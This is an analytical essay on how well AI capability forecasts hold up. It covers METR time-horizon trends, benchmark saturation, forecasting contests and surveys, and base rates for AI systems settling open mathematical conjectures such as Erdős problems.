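About four months after Claude Opus 4.5, the fastest of the three projections reaches 14 hours and the slowest reaches 8. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview around that time and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This result counts against the slowest projection, but it doesn't establish a doubling time even shorter than the fastest projection's, because a single model can lie well off a trend.

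### A curve that has yet to bend

Every projection in the table assumes exponential growth. A logistic curve, the S-shape that benchmark scores tend to follow, looks almost the same until it begins to level off. Suppose two benchmarks produce these scores, in per cent, after t years:

A(t) = 100/(1 + 198 × 3⁻ᵗ) and B(t) = 60/(1 + 118.8 × 3⁻ᵗ)

A rises towards 100% and B towards 60%.

| Year | Score on A | Score on B | Difference in points |
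|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 29.0% | 24.3% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 55.1% | 40.3% | 14.8 |
| 8 | 97.1% | 58.9% | 38.2 |

In year 3 the scores are less than one point apart. On a test of 200 questions, that is fewer than two correct answers, and luck alone would typically move either score by more than two points. So nobody could tell from four years of results which ceiling applies, even though the curves end up 40 points apart. A benchmark can have a ceiling below 100%, for example when some of its answer keys are wrong.

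Kwa and colleagues made the same point about time horizons. Their data covered 12 leading models and showed no sign of levelling off, so they considered it essentially impossible to predict when a plateau would come, if ever. They chose an exponential curve because it fitted very well with only two parameters.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was just as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, which has an extra parameter. They also fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted the logarithms, so misses on the newest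 and largest values added heavily to the error of METR's curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

Later models also provide a test of the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. With that point in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, the ceiling would be roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that, and the early Claude Mythos Preview reached at least four times as much. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the values are not strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Horizons did not level off where the curve predicted, though they could still do so at a higher level. Ge and colleagues had said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

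### When the source of progress changes

Ge and colleagues also suggested why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They modelled a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason, each following its own logistic curve. The base model's curve flattened in late 2024, but reasoning was taking off, so the product kept rising.

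A general result has been proved for the product of any number of logistic curves whose steep parts come one after another. The product first grows exponentially, but its growth rate drops each time a curve flattens, and it stops growing once the last one has flattened. If each curve represents a technology, sustained exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that they will, even if nobody can yet name the next one.

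That bet has been right so far. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes a new source of progress every year or two. Larger pretraining runs came first, followed by training in reasoning, longer thinking time and software that lets models act as agents. The article attributes this regularity to researchers noticing when one method yields less and looking for another. It puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at seven months before 2024 and four months since.

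Growth in computing power has a more definite limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that the total compute for training and running AI triples every year. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their share can at most double. After that, growth depends on building new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML's output lets chip production grow by 20% a year from 2029, and chips become 30% more efficient each year, compute will grow by about 50% a year. 80,000 Hours expects that progress that once took two years would then take three to five.

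If growth in METR's horizon slowed by the same proportion, the doubling time would rise from four months to between six and ten. Growth over two years would fall from 64-fold to between 5-fold and 16-fold. A curve fitted to data from before 2029 would not show this slowdown. The slowdown is not certain. 80,000 Hours also considers that trillions of dollars in revenue might pay for a way around the bottlenecks, or that AI systems might take over enough of the research to keep progress going. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and automated research to speed it up.

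Extrapolation may also predict too little change. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that people who start from present abilities imagine future systems as better versions of current ones. He cites, among other evidence, a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table leaves out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among the most prominent uses of AI nine years later. Forecasters couldn't have extrapolated trends in those abilities because there were no earlier scores to work from.

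Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he would start from the human brain. By his estimate, developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Finding one might take anywhere from the computation AI research has used so far, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution used. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, and cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding one by then is about 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the reasoning, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

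The number depends heavily on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly, which is convenient but which nobody has measured. The brain also shows only that tasks people can do are possible, so we can't use it to make an estimate for a conjecture that nobody has proved or a satisfiability formula too large for anyone to solve by hand.

Both arguments apply to the satisfiability question, which is set for the end of 2030. Slower growth in compute could reduce the yearly gains before then, and a new kind of solver could make the record of past gains irrelevant. A forecaster can assign a probability to each case, but can't get those probabilities from the data on past solvers.

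### When the benchmark runs out

Time horizons are already too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dates the last point on METR's plot to May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos. In June, METR published figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but described them as not robust.

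Extrapolations become unreliable further ahead because there are too few long tasks. To measure a horizon of one month, METR would need many month-long tasks on which the model succeeds about half the time, and people would have to do those tasks first. Four human attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 33,400 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study.

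Requiring a higher success rate can extend the usable trend for a while. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours put the best models at tasks of about three hours for 80% success, well within the range of the test tasks, and extrapolated to month-long tasks in 2028. But a forecast at 80% success predicts a different level of reliability, and models will eventually exceed the longest test tasks at that level too.

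Even if METR could build longer tasks, horizons measured on them might not follow the past trend. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. They don't dispute that past horizons grew exponentially, but they argue that nobody has a reason to expect the same relation between time and difficulty beyond the present tasks. If difficulty stays flat between a week and a month, horizons will rise quickly with little change in ability, and if difficulty rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall.

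The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The times also depend on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times.

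The tasks also don't cover all kinds of work. Software can score all of them automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy problems. But no task had more than eight of the features, so a forecast about writing research papers would still go beyond the data.

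Mathematics benchmarks have saturated even faster. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with checkable answers, and Tier 4 is the hardest set. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems out of 50, when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 80,000 Hours article gives a forecast from August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

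The scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of 50, and the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such revisions can change a score even when the model stays the same. A system that solves 20 of 50 problems scores 40%, but it would score 47% if the revision removed seven problems it could not solve, and corrected answer keys may raise its score further. No such revision could account for a rise of more than 90 points, but it could easily distort a forecast based on gains of a few points a year. Running the older models on the new set would make the scores comparable, if those models are still available.

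ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Extending a straight line through these two points gives about 40% on 3 September, while a logistic curve through the same points with a ceiling of 100% gives roughly 65%.

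On that day the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. The logistic curve had predicted the first score to within a few points, six weeks ahead and from only two earlier results, but the choice of harness changed the score by 37 points. The question of whether a model would pass 90% by the end of the summer therefore had no clear answer unless it named the harness.

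## How have forecasts of specific AI achievements turned out?

Forecasters have usually expected AI to succeed at benchmarks and mathematics contests later than it did. When company leaders and prominent researchers predicted what AI would do in hospitals, offices and cars, they often expected it too soon. Few forecasts of either kind gave both a date and a condition that anyone could check, so the record is small.

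### Go and the MATH benchmark

For years, the board game Go was the standard example of something computers did badly. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that year that programs were gaining about one rank a year, and extrapolated that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

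The trend in computer Go came from programs that judged a move largely by playing out many random games. AlphaGo added neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, so the old rate of progress no longer applied. Theorems about how hard Go is on boards of every size didn't help predict the result either, because the match used only one size.

Later in 2016, a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked the stricter question of when a program would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played themselves. The median answer was about 18 years. AlphaGo did not meet this condition, because it had trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

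Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes a more systematic test, which he set up in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
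| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When they made their forecasts, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and they didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had found even that predicted pace surprisingly fast.

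The size of the error on MATH was partly due to luck. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, which its developers published on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, who gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% even by 2026.

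Forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecast for the following June, and the MATH result of 69.6% was close to the middle of his distribution. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did on MATH and MMLU combined. Soon after the closing date, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but the original question did not allow calculators.

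### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for an event that they would predict differently. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at one of the next four Olympiads, up to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had looked through past problems and medal thresholds because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

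In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached the standard, with 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions.

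The threshold for gold that year was 35, so one point less would have meant silver. Christiano had given a silver or bronze medal a chance of roughly 20%, much higher than gold. He had also given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, which did not happen by his definition. A Google system solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest, in 2024. But Christiano's rule counted the third problem as the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, as was the case that year.

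Forecasters usually score such probabilities with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the gold medal:

- Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71
- Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85

If no AI had won gold, they would have scored 0.026 and 0.006. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance expects to score 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0% and 0.13 by saying 30%.

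Both scores for the gold medal are poor, but a single event isn't enough to show that either man reasoned badly. Events with a true probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve. The result was also only twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Brier scores become informative when averaged over many questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) averaged 0.081, and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Someone who gave 72% to a series of events that all happened would score about the same as the superforecasters.

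The wording of the Olympiad question changed both the forecasts and the answer. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that he had first given less than 4% to a gold medal by the end of 2025. He moved to 8% after studying the problems and settling on a more precise event, an AI built before the Olympiad. The original IMO Grand Challenge also required the AI's developers to release it as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the answer "no" even if the capability existed. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records another bettor's wager, which dropped the condition. Because OpenAI's model was unreleased, it would have failed the Grand Challenge's test but satisfied the bet.

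### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included a question about the Olympiad. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

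| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four failures are not independent. The same improvements in language models led to all the results, so anyone who underestimated those improvements would have been wrong in every row. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

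Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

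Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, which tests computer use. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they were 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extrapolating existing scores. Scores can also change after a forecast is resolved, as when Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

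The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Panel members disagree widely, which the median forecasts don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

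In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

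The miss is less decisive than it looks. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The website also changes its problems, so later scores could be lower, although the question can't now resolve below 33%. The reader added that earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them.

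*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a second LEAP forecast, from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The horizon would reach 3.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024, and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months, as it has since then. 80,000 Hours estimated that the best models had already reached about three hours by September.

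The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for a horizon of eight hours at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. At the seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, and at the four-month doubling time, around February 2027. The panel therefore expected a marked slowdown, and it is too early to tell whether it was right.

### Surveys of AI researchers

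Larger surveys ask researchers about many milestones. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds run by AI Impacts, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest. Errors on individual tasks in the first round were uneven. The median forecast was less than six years for a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and about 34 years for an AI as good as the best contestants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. No robot had matched the shop worker by 2022, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the Olympiad, a similar contest, nine years after the survey.

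*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents in 2023 gave several more milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building a payment processing site from scratch, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. A 50% chance by 2028 is compatible with a milestone being reached in 2024 or still being unmet in 2030, so we can't judge from any one milestone whether the researchers were too cautious. We could judge from a large set, because about half should be reached by their median dates if the forecasts are well calibrated.

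AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before the Olympiad result. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in a Hungarian business publication, shows that the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and finally 2042. This event is too general to count as a specific capability, but the revisions can suggest whether forecasters make full use of what they know. If they do, the next revision should be as likely to be later as earlier, since anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. However, three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and the respondents were not the same people each time.

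The survey's dates also depend heavily on how it describes the event. In the latest round, researchers' median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap was 69 years in 2023. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could be better and cheaper at all tasks for half a century before they could do all jobs. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

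The analyst has to make further choices to turn the answers into a single date. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, 30% and 10% chance by 2040. The mean is 43% and the median is 30%, so the date when the combined curve reaches 50% will depend on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median.

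Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 10% of those invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied, and it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less in the journals and conferences from which it drew its sample. These biases could shift the forecast dates in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the surveys which is larger.

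### Achievements that arrived late

Forecasts by prominent individuals give the opposite impression. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven public predictions it follows, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

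The site selects the most prominent predictions, so the success rate of one in five doesn't measure how accurate forecasts are in general. Some of the verdicts are also disputable, because "90% of code" could refer to one company or to the whole world, and "join the workforce" has no agreed test.

Self-driving cars are a clearer case, because the forecast gave a number and a date. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and in 2020 it had none. The obstacles to such a service go beyond driving ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster says that capability develops quickly but is deployed slowly, because a service has to expand from city to city and deal with regulation in each.

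*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted very fast progress in enough detail for its authors to grade it later. In early 2026 they estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, developments that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three. If the authors' assessment of their own work is right, the scenario was too fast but still closer than a forecast of almost no change.

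### Which way the errors run

Forecasters tended to underestimate AI results on mathematics, exams and programming, where software or a marker can check an answer and developers can train directly on similar tasks. They tended to overestimate progress that needed robots, customers or regulators. Participants in the Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million, so general caution about technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

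Part of the pattern comes from how benchmarks work. Researchers tend to build them around tasks that current systems do badly on, and a record score can't fall. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about six points too high, but it could be up to 87 points too low. Large errors near the bottom of a scale will therefore nearly always be underestimates. Smaller overestimates also happen, as with the image benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, where the forecast was about four points too high.

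Forecasts of scores seem more accurate than forecasts of named feats, but the comparison isn't fair. Most of the accurate score forecasts were made one year ahead, while those for the Olympiad were made three or more years ahead. A score forecast can also be nearly right, whereas a feat either happens or doesn't, and the gold medal depended on a single point. The superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute said a question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the accuracy of the answers would show whether it was.

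Forecasts of specific achievements are also harder to judge afterwards than forecasts of measured quantities. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten qualitative predictions that its author had made that January, including one that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI-proved theorems, she decided that this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her forecast of the time horizon was easier to judge, and by early March it already looked too low.

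Some questions don't measure what readers think they measure. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best match to reality, and the institute reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose the fast scenario should answer 30%, even if they think it has no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute agreed to describe the results more carefully.

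Selective reporting may distort the record more than any of this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 achievements and ten happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her average Brier score is 0.09. Her average for the ten that happened is 0.81, and an article covering only those would make it look as if experts always underestimate AI. Her average for the ninety that didn't happen is 0.01, so a list of only those would make her look nearly perfect. The Olympiad medal made news around the world, but there was no announcement in 2022 when the forecast date for the laundry robot passed.

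## Can the solution of a named open problem be predicted?

Forecasting when someone will settle a particular open problem in mathematics is harder than forecasting next year's benchmark score, because the problem has no past scores to extrapolate from. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. It stays open until someone proves or disproves it, which often takes decades.

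Nobody knows how difficult a conjecture is until it is solved. The open problems are the ones left over after mathematicians applied the methods they had. Some may need a new branch of mathematics, and others only a short argument that nobody has tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because people spend less time on problems they think are hard.

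The age of an open problem can mislead forecasters. In 1931, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that no such set could be denser than the powers of two by more than a constant factor. The question stayed open for 95 years. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 27 hours, at a cost of $405.

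### Base rates from past conjectures

A forecaster with no trend to extrapolate can still estimate how long conjectures usually stay open. The forecaster can express this as a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that someone settles a problem that is still open.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, looked up 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia. By January 2012 mathematicians had settled 60 of them. The data fitted a constant hazard rate λ of 0.01 a year, which gives

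P(settled within t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The chance of a solution is 1% over one year, 9.5% over ten and 63% over a hundred. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) analysed a similar list for AI Impacts and found that half of the conjectures were settled within about 117 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year.

Both studies included conjectures that were still open. An earlier estimate by Arbesman and Courtland, based on 18 problems that had all been solved, put the chance of P versus NP being settled by 2024 at roughly 50%. Leaving out open problems makes waiting times look too short. If ten conjectures are each solved after ten years and ten others are still open after 200, the solved ones alone suggest a typical wait of ten years.

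Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A constant chance of 1% a year gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, but the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years when they wrote. Over the remaining 12 years, the same rate gives only 11%. They mention allowing for the growing number of mathematicians, yet their figure matches the constant rate.

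If the rate is constant, a conjecture's age makes no difference. The Riemann hypothesis, at 167 years old, would be as likely to be solved this year as a conjecture posed last week. However, Hisano and Sornette found that other curves fitted their data about as well, so they could not tell which was right. A lognormal curve, for example, gives a 20-year-old conjecture a 1.2% chance of being solved each year and a 167-year-old one a 0.7% chance.

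The choice of conjectures also affects the estimated rate. A conjecture solved within a few years rarely becomes famous enough for Wikipedia's list, which makes the estimate too low. Bergal notes that old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone has solved them, which would make the estimate too high.

A more basic problem is that the hazard rate depends on how many people work on a conjecture, how often they try and how good their methods are, and AI can change all of these within months. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 groups of results after trying about 4,000 open problems. At 1% a year, mathematicians would have needed almost ten years to settle that many of the 4,000. The comparison is rough, because most of these problems were less famous than those on Wikipedia's list and presumably easier.

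AI also doesn't raise the solution rate equally for all problems. Suppose a model can solve a tenth of all open problems and none of the others. If its developer tries it on all of them, it solves that tenth within weeks, and the rate then returns to its old level until a better model arrives. An average over the whole period would be too low for those weeks and too high for the time after them.

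The rate also depends on whether anyone gives the problems to a model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reported that two models already on sale could prove one of the ten results after OpenAI had announced it. Knowing that a problem has a solution is a hint, but some problems may have stayed open only because nobody had tried a model on them.

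### Predicting one of 68 problems

Predicting that an AI system will solve some problem on a list is much easier than predicting which one. For example, Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that the proof assistant Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or about 3%, and four other models solved none.

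Suppose that a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. Its chance of solving at least one is

1 − 0.97⁶⁸ = 87%

A forecaster could bet on a success somewhere in the list with some confidence, but should still give any named problem only 3%.

The 87% depends on independence. A single new method might solve many of the problems at once, or a better model might raise the chances of all of them together. In each row of this table, a named problem has a 3% chance and the expected number of solutions is about two:

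| How the problems are linked | At least one solved | At least 17 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | less than one in a billion |
| 10% chance of a model that solves each with probability 30% | 10% | about 8.5% |
| 3% chance of a method that solves all 68 | 3% | 3% |

When problems share a method, solving none of them and solving many of them both become more likely. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. At 3% each, the chance of solving all seven would be about one in 46 billion if they were independent, but 3% if one insight solved them all. Adamczewski and Bloom consider such an insight possible, though they would find it very surprising.

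By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came at once in OpenAI's October release, which shows that solutions can arrive in groups. OpenAI used a different model from the one Epoch AI had tested, so the release doesn't show that the original 3% was wrong.

The 3% average mixed a few problems that GPT-6 Astra could solve almost every time with many that it seemed unable to solve, and nobody knew in advance which were which. Across the official run and further attempts, some with larger budgets, the model solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. It solved three others in some attempts but not all, and it failed in all 172 attempts on another 56 problems. If each attempt at problem 74 had a 3% chance of success, the chance of six successes in a row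 would be less than one in a billion.

Even the score of two depended on the exact spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI measured its spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. This let the official run go over the limit, and the model disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture after spending $405. Epoch AI did not count the result because it came after the limit had been passed. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

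### Results from May to November 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks. The proof filled 18 pages, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

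In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol on the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points joined by lines, a set of closed loops can cover every line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would split the network. According to Scientific American, people contributed a prompt telling the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. The proof combined and extended methods that people had already tried. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, found it surprisingly short.

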